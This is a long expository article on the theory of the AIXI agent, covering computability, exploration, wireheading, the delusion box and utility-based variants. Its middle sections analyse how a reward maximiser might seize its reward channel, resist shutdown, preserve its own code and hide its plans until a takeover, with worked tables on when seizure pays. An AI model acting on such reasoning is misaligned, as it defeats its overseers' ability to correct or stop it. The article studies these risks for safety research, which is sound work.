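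Members of an AGI mailing list discussed AIXI and AIXItl in the early 2000s, and Hutter published unsigned extracts as *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. One contributor called the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", since AIXItl tries every possible program before it finds the best one. Another liked the research but thought that some of its unstated assumptions were "subtly misleading". A more optimistic member estimated, without giving a calculation, that the exponent could be small enough in practice for human-level AGI on silicon. In Hutter's bound the exponent is the program's length, and even 100 bits is far too many, so the estimate makes sense only for a method that avoids trying every program. Hutter thought that a direct implementation would work at best for toy problems, and that removing the factor 2^*l* without losing generality would be very difficult.

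### How far computation can approach AIXI

Hutter expected AIXItl's behaviour to approach AIXI's, "in some sense", as the limits on time, program length and proof length grow. In *On the Computability of AIXI*, Leike and Hutter (2015) asked whether AIXI is *limit computable*, meaning that a program could keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody could tell when it had settled. They considered this a minimum requirement for an ideal agent, because an ideal that no ordinary computer can approach would be useless as a guide to practical research.

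AIXI fails this test if it has no last cycle and discounts later rewards, at least under Hutter's original definition. One difficulty is that when two actions have exactly the same value, better and better approximations may keep switching which one is slightly ahead, forever. Another is that the original definition counts only futures in which the environment never stops producing observations, and no finite computation can confirm that a program will run forever.

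Leike and Hutter remedied both difficulties by counting the rewards that arrive before an environment stops and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. A program can then keep its current choice until another action is clearly ahead, and the resulting agent is limit computable. Accepting such a margin is also enough to make an AIXI with a fixed last cycle limit computable. AIXI can therefore serve as a target for approximation if nearly optimal actions are good enough.

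In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) answered the question of whether a computable prediction method could be simple, like AIXI's definition, and still learn almost anything. He defined a predictor as learning a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it, and he allowed the predictor unlimited time, memory and data.

No computable predictor learns every computable sequence. For any such predictor, one can write a program that runs it and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. Suppose a predictor starts with 0 and then always predicts that the last digit will repeat. The program outputs 1, the predictor predicts 1, the program outputs 0, and so on. The result is 101010…, an obvious pattern that this predictor gets wrong every time.

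The program that defeats a predictor is only slightly longer than the predictor itself, so every simple predictor fails on some simple sequence. Legg concluded that a predictor able to learn all sequences of complexity up to *n* bits must have a complexity of about *n* bits or more. Some predictors achieve this with slightly more than *n* bits. Simple predictors can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random digits followed by zeros forever.

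AIXItl is consistent with this result, even though its own program is short, because it is only compared with programs that answer within *t* steps. The sequence that defeats it also has a short program, but that program must run AIXItl to produce each digit, which takes far longer than *t* steps.

Legg also found that, beyond a moderate level of complexity, the analysis of prediction algorithms is limited by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, by which any sufficiently strong, consistent formal system leaves some true statements unproved. This was a problem for the Singularity Institute, which wanted proofs about very capable systems. The result does not rule out proofs about a particular system designed to be easy to analyse, and a useful AI would not have to learn every sequence up to a given complexity. It is separate from Legg's failed attempt that year to prove limits on guarantees of ethical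 behaviour.

### Priors that stop AIXI exploring

Hutter's results for AIXI hold for any universal Turing machine, including very bad ones. Leike and Hutter constructed a machine that makes AIXI follow a fixed policy because it expects punishment for deviating. They called the resulting prior *dogmatic*.

Suppose the fixed policy for the greenhouse is never to open the roof, which earns an average reward of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. Opening the roof on warm days would earn 0.9, but the agent does not know this. The dogmatic prior gives a weight of 0.5 to an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the roof stays closed, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the roof opens. It gives the ordinary prior a weight of 0.05, so every computable environment still has some weight and the dogmatic prior is still universal.

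The two weights have a ratio of 10 to 1, so the agent assigns the threat a probability of 10/11. If it keeps the roof closed, it expects 0.2 whether or not the threat is real. If it opens the roof, it gets 0 with probability 10/11 and at most 1 with probability 1/11. That averages to at most about 0.09, so it keeps the roof closed.

Nothing it observes afterwards changes this, because both hypotheses predict the same observations while the roof stays closed. The ratio remains 10 to 1, and only opening the roof could show that the threat is empty. AIXI can abandon the policy only if its expected reward from following it falls to 0.1 or less, and giving the ordinary prior a smaller weight lowers this threshold further. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the weighted mixture itself.

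Leike and Hutter agreed that such machines should count as unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine with which to exclude them. One possible rule is that programs for an ordinary machine must need only a few extra bits to run on the chosen one, but the machine in the greenhouse example passes because they need at most four. Also requiring that programs for the chosen machine need only a few extra bits to run on the ordinary one would not help much if the fixed policy is simple, and someone would still have to choose the ordinary machine.

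A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than acting at random. Leike and Hutter imagined a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct binary digit, and a policy that gets only every third digit right. AIXI with a dogmatic prior for this policy would average 1/3 per step, while guessing by coin toss would average 1/2. If the agent counted only its next reward, the threat of permanent punishment would not deter it, and it would succeed at the task.

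The choice of machine also determines which agents score well on the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI defined with one machine can score close to the minimum when the measure uses another, and with some machines an agent that does nothing scores close to the maximum.

Pareto optimality turned out to be even weaker, because every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. If a policy has a rival that does better in some environment, the two must choose different actions after some shared history. Some computable environment repeats that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the original policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it is not an improvement in every environment. A controller that never opens the roof is therefore Pareto optimal, just as AIXI is.

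Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI has no remaining optimality result that is both substantial and independent of the choice of universal Turing machine. Their proofs do not show that AIXI would do badly with an ordinary machine. AIXI still learns to predict the rewards of the policy it follows, and Hutter's theorem about ergodic environments still holds for agents that consider only such environments. But the theory lost its assurance that AIXI would do well whatever machine its designers chose, and anyone hoping to use the model to prove things about a real AI would have needed that assurance.

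### Adding exploration

Leike and Hutter traced the problem to a lack of exploration. An agent that discounts later rewards has to start exploiting its knowledge early, while it still depends heavily on its prior, so it may never collect the evidence that would correct the prior. The remedy is to explore more than Bayes-optimality requires, as Tor Lattimore's 2013 agent BayesExp does. Its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero in every computable environment, whichever universal machine defines its prior.

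In *Thompson sampling*, another method, the agent picks one environment at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if it were real, and then picks again. In the greenhouse example, roughly one pick in eleven would be an environment from the ordinary prior, and in some of these the best action is to open the roof. Once the agent opens it and goes on receiving rewards, the threat loses all its weight. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) proves that the expected difference between the agent's value and the best possible value goes to zero. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, the total reward it loses compared with an agent that knew the environment from the start grows more slowly than time, so the average loss per step goes to zero.

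These guarantees are weaker than they sound, because they compare the agent only with the best it can still achieve from its present position. An agent that walks into a trap and can never earn reward again is doing as well as possible from then on. Leike and Hutter pointed out that BayesExp has to explore even when it knows that doing so is very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. If the threat in the greenhouse were real, the exploring agent would lose everything and AIXI with the dogmatic prior would have been right. No agent can avoid both mistakes in every environment, so no general theorem can determine how much a safe agent should explore.

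Researchers are still looking for agents with such guarantees. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, introduced AIQI, an agent that predicts the total reward that will follow each available action, based on the reward that followed its earlier actions, without modeling its environment. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and occasionally a random one. AIXI would predict how opening the roof affects the greenhouse and search the possible futures, while AIQI would predict only the reward that follows opening it.

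Kim and Lee proved that, with suitable settings, AIQI's shortfall from the best achievable value eventually stays below any chosen margin. They say AIQI is the first agent without a model of its environment proved to do this in such a general setting. Lattimore and Hutter showed in 2011 that no agent can do this for margins below 1/4 without making random choices, which rules out AIXI. But AIXI is self-optimising in classes of environments where this is possible, while AIQI is not guaranteed to be.

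The proof for AIQI requires its hypotheses to include the correct prediction of its own future rewards. This condition is demanding because those rewards depend on how AIQI will act, which depends on its predictions. Kim and Lee can satisfy it with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that no computer can fully reproduce. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation of AIQI. They still regard AIXI as a useful theoretical model of powerful goal-driven AI.

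## Whether AIXI would take control of its own reward

AIXI's designers can tell it what they want only by sending rewards, which have to pass through physical equipment such as a sensor, a cable or a button. An agent that controlled this equipment could give itself the highest reward at every step without doing its task. Researchers call this *wireheading*, which originally meant direct stimulation of the brain's reward centre.

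*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) treats wireheading as a special case of *reward hacking*, the exploitation of a badly specified reward. Suppose the greenhouse computer earns its points by keeping the soil damp while the plants freeze. The sensor works correctly, but the designers chose the wrong thing to measure. If the computer instead puts a damp cloth over the sensor, it is wireheading, because it has interfered with the measurement. A better choice of reward could save the plants from the cold, but it would not stop the agent from using the cloth. Preventing wireheading requires a design in which the agent cannot gain control of its reward signal.

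### Early versions of the argument

In April 2002 Hutter described his theory on an internet mailing list and invited discussion. The computer engineer Wei Dai replied the next day in *Re: decision theory papers* (Dai, 2002). He pointed out that in Hutter's model the environment computes the rewards, so the agent's real objectives are hidden in the environment's program. He asked how that program could be clever enough to judge the agent. He argued that if the evaluator was less intelligent than the agent, the agent would find the evaluator's weaknesses and collect rewards without achieving anything, as drug abusers do, and that assuming a clever enough evaluator would only move the problem elsewhere. Dai suggested putting the evaluation inside the agent instead, and later recalled that Hutter had not replied.

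Dai did not claim that the agent would harm anyone. The stronger version of the argument adds that people who lost control of the rewards would probably try to switch the machine off, so an agent that counts future rewards has a reason to stop them. AIXI would have this reason even without an instinct of self-preservation, because its hypotheses predict that rewards stop after a successful shutdown, which makes the total reward low.

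Yudkowsky, at the Singularity Institute, was using AIXI as a warning by about 2003. Goertzel had told him on the AGI mailing list that he expected to learn about the morality of AI by experimenting with real systems. Yudkowsky offered to show that this strategy, applied to AIXI, would "wipe out the human species". He valued AIXI as a test because it is completely defined, so nobody can defend it by appealing to features it will have later. He was most worried about a silent failure, in which the AI seems to learn good behaviour until it is intelligent enough to do without its teachers. Goertzel agreed that this could happen, but he had found nothing in Yudkowsky's writings that supported even a rough estimate of how likely it was.

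In an October 2004 discussion of the Gödel machine with Yudkowsky, Dai remarked that the machine's designers might define its utility function carelessly, a problem "inherited from AIXI", and that he could not see how anyone could define one safely for a general AI. Yudkowsky (2004), in *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, called this the whole problem of Friendly AI "in a nutshell". Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) writes in a LessWrong entry that Yudkowsky also argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel, and so would not do what its users tried to train it to do, citing a message to the SL4 mailing list, apparently from January 2005.

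### Hutter's answer

Hutter accepted part of this in his 2005 book, *Universal Artificial Intelligence*. He wrote that an intelligent enough agent might get more reward by manipulating or threatening the people who teach it. He called this a general sociological problem that any successful AI would cause, rather than one specific to AIXI.

He was less worried about direct tampering. If there are no humans to manipulate, for instance because the rewards serve a survival function, AIXI "may directly hack into its reward feedback". But he thought this was unlikely to help its long-term survival, so AIXI would probably resist, just as most people avoid hard drugs because of the long-term consequences. At a conference in 2010 he said he could prove that AIXI would not tamper with its reward in some cases, though not all.

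The comparison with drugs is imperfect because people who avoid heroin are protecting their health, work and friendships, which they value for their own sake. AIXI values survival only as a means to more reward, so it has no reason to avoid tampering with its reward signal unless that would reduce the total.

Suppose AIXI has 100 steps left, and honest work earns 0.6 per step, or 60 in all. Seizing the reward channel costs 10 unpaid steps and then yields 1 per step, or 90 in all. If a failed attempt ends all rewards, seizure has an expected value of 90 times the chance of surviving the attempt. It beats honest work when that chance is above 60/90, or 2/3. The answer changes with the horizon, the pay and the risk of shutdown:

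| Situation | Expected total from honest work | Total from successful seizure | Chance of survival needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps, honest work pays 0.6 | 60 | 90 | Above 2/3 |
| 15 steps, honest work pays 0.6 | 9 | 5 | Seizure never wins |
| 100 steps, honest work pays 0.95 | 95 | 90 | Seizure never wins |
| 1,000 steps, honest work pays 0.95 | 950 | 990 | Above 0.96 |
| 100 steps, honest work pays 0.6, with a 1% chance of shutdown after each step | 38 | 90 | Above 0.42 |

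In the last case, I​t is assumed that nobody can switch the agent off after a successful seizure.

Even a full reward of 1 for every honest step would not remove the incentive to seize control in that case. Honest work would be worth about 63, and seizure would still be worth more if the chance of survival were above 0.70. An agent that already earns the highest reward can therefore have a reason to act against people who might interrupt it.

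Discounting also changes the calculation. Suppose the agent lives forever and multiplies the value of a reward by a factor γ for every step of delay. Honest work is then worth 0.6/(1 − γ), and a seizure that is certain to succeed is worth γ¹⁰/(1 − γ). Seizure is worth more only if γ¹⁰ is greater than 0.6, so γ must be above about 0.95. An agent with a lower γ keeps working, but it is also poor at long projects. Even at γ = 0.95, a reward 50 steps away counts for less than 8 per cent of its full value.

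Hutter's prediction is therefore right for some agents and wrong for others, and an agent can move from one group to the other as it learns. In the 100-step example, AIXI works honestly while it estimates that it has a 0.6 chance of surviving if it seizes control of its reward, and stops working honestly when that estimate reaches 0.7. Its teachers would see only good behaviour until then, as in the silent failure Yudkowsky described to Goertzel.

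### What Hutter did or did not concede

In a 2012 reply to Holden Karnofsky, a critic of the Institute, Yudkowsky claimed that Hutter had accepted the argument and realised, after some discussion with the Institute's staff, that AIXI would "kill off its users and seize control of its reward button". When a LessWrong contributor who knew Hutter slightly asked him about this, Hutter answered, "I never said that. These are mainly open questions."

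The contributor had also asked Carl Shulman, who had made a similar claim about "the AIXI originators". Shulman remembered overhearing part of a conversation at a Singularity Summit in which Schmidhuber first resisted the argument and later agreed. Because he was remembering Schmidhuber, his account does not support the claim about Hutter.

Yudkowsky encouraged the contributor to publish the denial. He suggested that Hutter tended to "unconvince himself" and need convincing again, but admitted that his own memory might be wrong. He also recalled that Hutter had responded to the concern with a variant of AIXI that discounted future reward extremely steeply. This agent would sit in its box pressing its reward button as long as it expected no disturbance in the next five seconds. Yudkowsky proposed that he and Hutter record a public dialogue to settle the matter. Without a record of the original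 conversation, nobody can tell whose memory is right. Hutter's 2005 book shows that he took manipulation and threats seriously, but it does not contain the concession that Yudkowsky attributed to him.

Hutter's later work takes the danger as its starting point. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2020) begins with the thesis that an AGI would by default seek power, including power over humans, and presents its own design as an exception. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies the thesis to AIXI, which it says would "arguably" seek power even at its creators' expense, whatever form of reward they chose to give it. The paper does not present this claim as a theorem. Neither paper establishes what Hutter believed before 2012.

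### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011) gave the argument a formal setting in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* by imagining a *delusion box*, a device that sits between the environment and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends out an ordinary action and a program for the box. The box runs this program on whatever the environment sends back, and the agent receives only the result. The initial program leaves its input unchanged.

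Ring and Orseau compared four agents that share AIXI's look-ahead but maximise different things:

| Agent | What it maximises | Does it use the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | The reward in its observations | Yes, to set every reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, defined by its observations, as soon as possible | Yes, to show itself the shortest series of observations that counts as success |
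| Prediction-seeking | Correct predictions of its next observation | Yes, to feed itself a predictable series |
| Knowledge-seeking | The weight of the possible environments it can rule out | Not consistently, because the box would hide the world it wants to learn about |

Let P be the probability that the reinforcement-learning agent assigns to having a delusion box, and let r be the average reward it expects if it has one but does not use it. Using the box earns 1 per step if the box exists, so the expected reward is at least P. Leaving the box alone earns r if the box exists and at most 1 if it does not, so the expected reward is at most P × r + (1 − P). Using the box is therefore the better choice once P is above 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.6, the agent will use the box by the time it considers one about 71 per cent likely. It may do so at a lower probability, because the calculation assumes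 the maximum reward whenever there is no box.

The goal-seeking agent can need much less confidence, because Ring and Orseau's definition halves the value of success with each step of delay. If honest effort takes ten steps and the box can display success in three, the agent prefers the box if it assigns it a probability above 1/128.

These results assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as it needs to be that the box exists. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior might never run the experiments that would reveal the box. Ring and Orseau called their results "statements" supported by "arguments", and *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) notes that these arguments, though written formally, are not complete proofs.

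So far the agent could delude itself without risk, because nothing could damage it. Ring and Orseau therefore also considered environments that can rewrite the agent's program. In their simplest case, the only replacement is a "simpleton" program that always sets its own reward to 0. The original agent can give itself a reward of 1 at every step until its program is replaced, so its total reward depends only on how long that program runs. They concluded that the ideal reward maximiser in this case behaves exactly like an agent whose only purpose is to preserve its code.

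This is a serious problem for Hutter's comparison with drugs. A drug user becomes less able to look after himself, but Ring and Orseau's reinforcement learner falsifies only the reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world, reason, and use all its abilities to protect itself. It may be able to do this without attacking anyone. Ring and Orseau listed hiding and negotiating, as well as eliminating threats, as ways a goal-seeking agent might find safety. Which of these an agent prefers depends on the resources each requires and its chances of success, and the delusion-box argument does not determine either.

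### Dewey's criticism and later work

Daniel Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, published the same year, drew the broader conclusion that AGIs based on reinforcement learning would often act in ways that conflict with human goals. A reinforcement learner in the real world aims to maximise expected reward, which differs from whatever its designers use the rewards to encourage. More training would not remove the conflict, because it teaches the agent how to get rewards but does not change its goal. Dewey proposed instead an agent that learns a utility function from evidence about what people value.

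Welch (2011), in an online discussion of Dewey's paper, agreed that a sufficiently intelligent reward maximiser would fall victim to wireheading, but objected that any working version of Dewey's alternative would have to be a reward maximiser too. That depends on whether the agent chooses between predicted states of the world or predicted readings of its own score. Yampolskiy, in a survey accepted for publication in June 2013, still considered wireheading an unsolved problem for self-improving agents above a certain level of ability, although many people believed that such machines would choose not to wirehead.

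*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) extends the argument to the period before an agent can tamper with its reward. An agent that expects to gain control later has a reason to preserve itself now and hide its plans. It might keep earning ordinary rewards only to avoid suspicion, since they are tiny compared with what it could collect after a takeover. The paper distinguishes such an agent from a simple reinforcement learner, which may merely associate high rewards with actions that people like. AIXI is the more dangerous kind because it is defined to maximize reward. A trained program does not necessarily have the goal that its training rewarded, so the argument about AIXI does not automatically apply to it.

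### Teaching values with smiles

Rewards can also fail when the agent does not tamper with the equipment that measures them. In June 2006 Yudkowsky argued about this by email with Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin. In 2001 Hibbard had proposed machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then "hard-wire" what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, rewarding them for human happiness and punishing them for unhappiness.

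Yudkowsky used the proposal as an example of technical failure in a draft chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He compared it with a story in which the US Army trained a neural network to detect camouflaged tanks, but the network learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A network trained on smiling faces might likewise respond to tiny pictures of smiley faces. He asked whether a superintelligence with such a network for its values would fill the galaxy with molecular smileys.

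Hibbard objected that he had never proposed a network like the Army's, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do. He had also changed his design in 2004 to use two layers. One kept learning from people's agreement what human happiness is, and the other learned to act in ways that produce it.

Yudkowsky (2006), in *Re: Two draft papers*, answered that any algorithm that learned from examples and rewards would have this fault. While the AI is young, it cannot make molecular smileys, so nobody gets a chance to correct it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, their vast number outweighs its teachers' frowns. He added that he would have liked to use AIXI as a mathematically clear example of a similar problem, but introducing it would have taken too much space.

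Hibbard (2006) replied the next day, asking whether Yudkowsky was claiming that reinforcement learning must fail at intelligence or at friendliness. He thought it was contradictory for an AI to be able to take over the galaxy but not to distinguish a smiley from a person. He withdrew the idea of hard-wired recognition and asked for a stronger test case. In his preferred scenario, the AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy, so it would have no motive to kill unhappy people. It would also average happiness across people, so it could not improve its score just by changing their number.

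On 12 June, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that he meant a failure of friendliness. He distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as people want. Any network can tell a photograph of a smile from a smiley, because the pixels differ. Suppose its training data contain three human smiles marked "plus" and twelve dogs, cats, boats and cars marked "minus". The rules "human smiles only" and "anything smile-shaped" both fit these examples perfectly. They give different results only when smileys appear, and nothing in the new pictures indicates which rule the programmers meant. A network the size of a planet would have the same problem with the same examples. He thought the two-layer design only moved the problem, since the AI might fill the world with tiny loudspeakers saying "Yes! Good job!"

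Hibbard (2006) replied on 15 June that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, not a particular algorithm. He counted evolution, the scientific method and probably the human brain as examples, so he did not think a fault in one kind of network discredited the whole approach. He argued that people agree almost unanimously that a smiley is not a human being, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn to classify as they do if it was rewarded for agreeing with them. He doubted that anyone could prove that an AI would stay friendly forever, and thought that a design more likely to be friendly was about the best one could hope for. In his public summary, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), he accused Yudkowsky of being more concerned with "dramatic effect than with truth".

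Hibbard was right that the tank story proves nothing about reinforcement learning in general. More varied examples, or a chance to ask people about doubtful cases, could rule out the smiley rule. But his answer depends on rewarding the machine for agreement with humans, and the machine receives only a signal that people agree. Even if it correctly interprets what they mean, it can get more reward by producing the signal in some other way.

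AIXI shows more clearly than the smileys that an agent can be both highly intelligent and completely indifferent to its teachers' intentions. It could predict exactly which faces people would call human and still prefer the smileys if they brought more reward. This answers Hibbard's charge of inconsistency with an exact definition from within his own framework, although it does not establish that every reinforcement learner would behave this way. Hibbard later took up the problem himself in *Model-based Utility Functions*, where he wrote that we will not want powerful AI agents to delude themselves and looked for a way to prevent it that was not limited to the specialised knowledge-seeking agent.

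## Goals about the world in place of a reward signal

The obvious repair is to keep AIXI's prior and look-ahead but score outcomes with a utility function instead of adding up rewards. Anja Heinisch, in *universal agents and utility functions*, which she wrote as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, gave the formula for a version in which a utility function *u* of the whole history replaces the sum of rewards:

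$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} u(a_1 o_1 \ldots a_m o_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The capital U still stands for the universal Turing machine, and the rest of the formula is unchanged. AIXI is the special case in which the observations include rewards and *u* adds them up. Heinisch therefore called choosing *u* a strictly harder problem than choosing rewards, since the designers have to write down the whole function before the agent starts. She also called the approach strictly safer, but that cannot be true for every *u*, because AIXI's own sum of rewards is a permitted *u*.

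### From histories to worlds

In *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, Alex Mennen objected that such an agent could still use a delusion box, because a history records only what the agent does and what reaches its senses. The designers could make *u* penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any gap in the penalties.

Mennen proposed a utility function that depends on the program *q* and the agent's actions, because these two determine everything that happens, whether or not the agent sees it. Since *q* appears only in the last sum, he moved *u* inside that sum:

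$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 \ldots o_m} u(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In the greenhouse, *u* could run *q* with the agent's actions, find the plants in the computation and count the living ones. A damp cloth over the sensor would change the reading but not the count. Mennen concluded that this agent would be in no danger of wireheading. His conclusion depends on a *u* that can work out everything that happens in any program and judge how desirable it is.

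This agent's goals can also depend on differences it will never observe. Suppose a 3-bit and a 4-bit program predict the same sensor readings whatever the agent does, but 20 plants are alive in the first and none in the second, where the sensor has jammed. The first program has 2/3 of the weight, so the agent expects about 13 living plants (2/3 × 20). No evidence can change this estimate, so it will always depend on the prior, and therefore on the choice of universal Turing machine.

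### When the expected utility does not exist

Expected utility is an average, and an average over infinitely many programs may not exist. This problem doesn't arise for AIXI because its rewards come from a finite set. It doesn't arise for Heinisch's version either if the agent has a fixed horizon and finitely many possible observations, since there are then only finitely many histories and one of them has the highest utility. Mennen's *u* can have a different value for each of infinitely many programs, so he had to assume that *u* is bounded.

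Suppose that for every length *n*, some program of *n* bits yields a utility of 4^n. Its weight is 2^−n, so it adds 2^−n × 4^n = 2^n to the expected utility. The 10-bit program adds 1,024 and the 20-bit program adds more than a million. The terms keep growing, so the sum has no finite value.

Harsher weights look like an easy cure. With 8^−n instead of 2^−n, the same programs would add only 2^−n each, and their sum would be finite. But de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proved that such adjustments do not help. His agent sends a whole number to an unknown environment and receives a whole number back. It has already tested finitely many inputs and is considering a new one. He assumed the following:

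- The agent's hypotheses include every computable function that agrees with the tests so far.
- Each of these functions has a positive probability. The probabilities may be uncomputable, but some computable function gives a positive lower limit for each.
- The utility of an output is unbounded, and its absolute value is never less than that of some unbounded computable function.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of the new input is undefined. The proof uses B(n), the largest output that any of the first *n* programs gives for the new input. B exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. For each *n*, de Blanc constructed a hypothesis that matches the known test results but gives the new input an output whose utility is at least B(n) in absolute value. The probability of this hypothesis has a computable lower bound, and B(n) exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely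 often. Infinitely many terms of the expected utility sum therefore have an absolute value of at least 1, so the sum does not converge.

Weights of 8^−n are small enough to offset programs that predict 4^n, but not other programs that predict far more. A slowly growing utility function fails for the same reason. If utility is the logarithm of the number of plants, some programs predict enough plants to offset the logarithm. For a computable utility function in this setting, expected utilities exist if and only if the function is bounded.

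Two years later, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly, as AIXI does. Each observation depends on all the actions so far, and utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of observations. The assumptions about the prior are much the same. The utility function has to be "computably unbounded from above", which means that for any chosen number, a program can find a finite sequence of observations that guarantees a higher utility, whatever comes later. Suppose utility is the number of plants that a camera counts on the last day of summer, with no upper limit. A sequence that includes a final count of 1,000 guarantees a utility of 1,000.

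For such a function, the expected utility of every policy is either undefined or infinite, and it is undefined if the function is also computably unbounded from below. In either case, the agent could not use expected utility to prefer one policy to another.

De Blanc considered several ways to avoid the problem. One is to drop the assumption that utility depends on observations, which he found philosophically questionable because it is like caring about your perception of your friends instead of your friends. His theorem would no longer apply, but the example with 4^n shows that the sum can still diverge. Another is to use an uncomputable utility function, such as the length of the shortest program that produces the agent's observations. Under a simple policy, an environment program of *n* bits cannot make this length much larger than *n*, so its term is roughly *n* × 2^−n. Such terms have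 a finite sum, but hardly anyone wants an agent with that goal.

He also suggested a smaller set of hypotheses. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Hibbard goes further and restricts the definitions of AI systems to finite sets, which he considers adequate for a finite universe. A finite list of programs always gives a finite sum, but that is not enough to ensure sensible decisions. If the list in the 4^n example stops at 100 bits, the last program adds 2^100, which is more than all the others together. The agent would base its choices mainly on that program, even though its weight is less than one in 10³⁰.

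### What a bounded utility function costs

De Blanc thought the simplest solution might be to bound the utility function. Expected utility is an average, so if every outcome's utility lies between two limits, the expected utility does too. In the 4^n example, suppose utility is capped at a million. Programs of up to 9 bits then add 1,022 to the expected utility, and all the longer ones add about 1,953, for a total of about 2,975.

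About two thirds of this total still comes from programs whose combined weight is only 0.2 per cent. A high limit makes the sum finite, but remote possibilities can still determine the agent's decisions. Lowering the limit reduces their influence but makes the agent nearly indifferent between good outcomes and much better ones.

For example, let the utility of N plants be N/(N + 1,000), which never reaches 1. A million plants have a utility of about 0.9990 and a billion about 0.999999. An agent with this utility function would rather have a million plants for certain than a 99.9 per cent chance of a billion and a 0.1 per cent chance of none. Anyone who thinks that every plant, or every life, should count equally has to reject this function and every other bounded one.

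Heinisch suggested keeping unbounded utilities and changing the number system instead. She favoured the Levi-Civita field, which has infinite and infinitesimal quantities that a computer can approximate. An agent could then treat one outcome as infinitely worse than another. She offered this as a possible solution but did not prove that the sums would always exist.

### When there is no best policy

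An agent that lives forever may have no best policy, even if every policy has a finite value. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Cole Wyeth and Hutter, gives the example of an agent that can press a button once. Pressing it at step *t* is worth 1 − 1/t, and never pressing it is worth 0. Pressing it one step later is always worth more, as in Hutter's holiday example. Mennen had used almost the same example in 2012.

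Wyeth and Hutter avoid this by requiring *u* to be continuous. For any infinite history, the highest and lowest utilities among all histories that share its first *n* steps must both approach its own utility as *n* grows. The button violates this condition, because never pressing it is worth 0, while a history that matches this one for the first million steps can be worth almost 1. With a discount of 5 per cent per step, the utility becomes continuous, and the best time to press is step 5.

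They proved that an optimal policy always exists when *u* is continuous. With finitely many possible actions and observations, a continuous utility function is also bounded, so requiring continuity also avoids de Blanc's problem.

The continuity condition excludes some goals people might want. Suppose the utility is 1 if the greenhouse never freezes and 0 if it ever does. A history with a first frost on day 10,000 matches a frost-free history for 9,999 days, yet their utilities differ by 1, and the difference stays 1 however late the first frost comes. A goal that counts each frost-free day for 1 per cent less than the day before would be continuous, but it would give almost no weight to the distant future.

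For designers who do not want to impose the condition, Mennen suggested having the agent pick a policy at the first step whose expected utility is within a small margin of the best achievable, and follow it forever. With a margin of 0.01, the agent could decide to press the button at step 101. It must keep to that decision because, if it reconsidered at step 101, it would see a reason to wait again.

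### Hypotheses that stop making predictions

Some of AIXI's programs eventually stop producing observations, and no algorithm can identify them all in advance. As a result, AIXI's probabilities for the next observation can add up to less than 1. Once utility replaces reward, the designers have to decide how the agent should value the missing probability.

Wyeth and Hutter compare two interpretations of the missing probability. The usual interpretation treats it as the probability that the agent dies, so *u* must also assign a value to every history that ends. In the other, the program has failed to make a prediction, and the agent does not know what comes next. The agent then considers every way of distributing the missing probability over possible continuations and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. This calculation is called a *Choquet integral*.

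The interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of their examples, a safe action pays 1 and a risky action pays 2, but each use of the risky action has a 50 per cent chance of ending the interaction before the payment. The reward at step *t* counts for 2^−t of its face value. Solomonoff's own remedy, which roughly amounts to ignoring programs that have stopped and rescaling the others, gives a third answer:

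| Treatment of the missing probability | Always safe | Always risky |
|---|---|---|
| The agent dies and receives nothing more | 1 | 2/3 |
| The agent assumes the worst possible continuation, with a reward of 1 per step | 1 | 4/3 |
| The agent ignores the missing share and rescales the rest | 1 | 2 |

An agent that expects death prefers the safe policy, while the other two prefer the risky one. If rewards can be 0 but never negative, the worst continuation gives zero reward, so the first two methods agree and the question does not affect AIXI in its standard form. When all rewards are negative, an agent that expects death has a reason to seek it, because it would stop the negative rewards.

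Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a program's silence usually corresponds to death, and they admit that ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. The pessimistic method has a technical advantage because a program can approximate the method's values from below under mild conditions. This is not always possible for the values that include death. They describe their analysis as "exploratory and not very deep".

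### Translating a goal into a new model of the world

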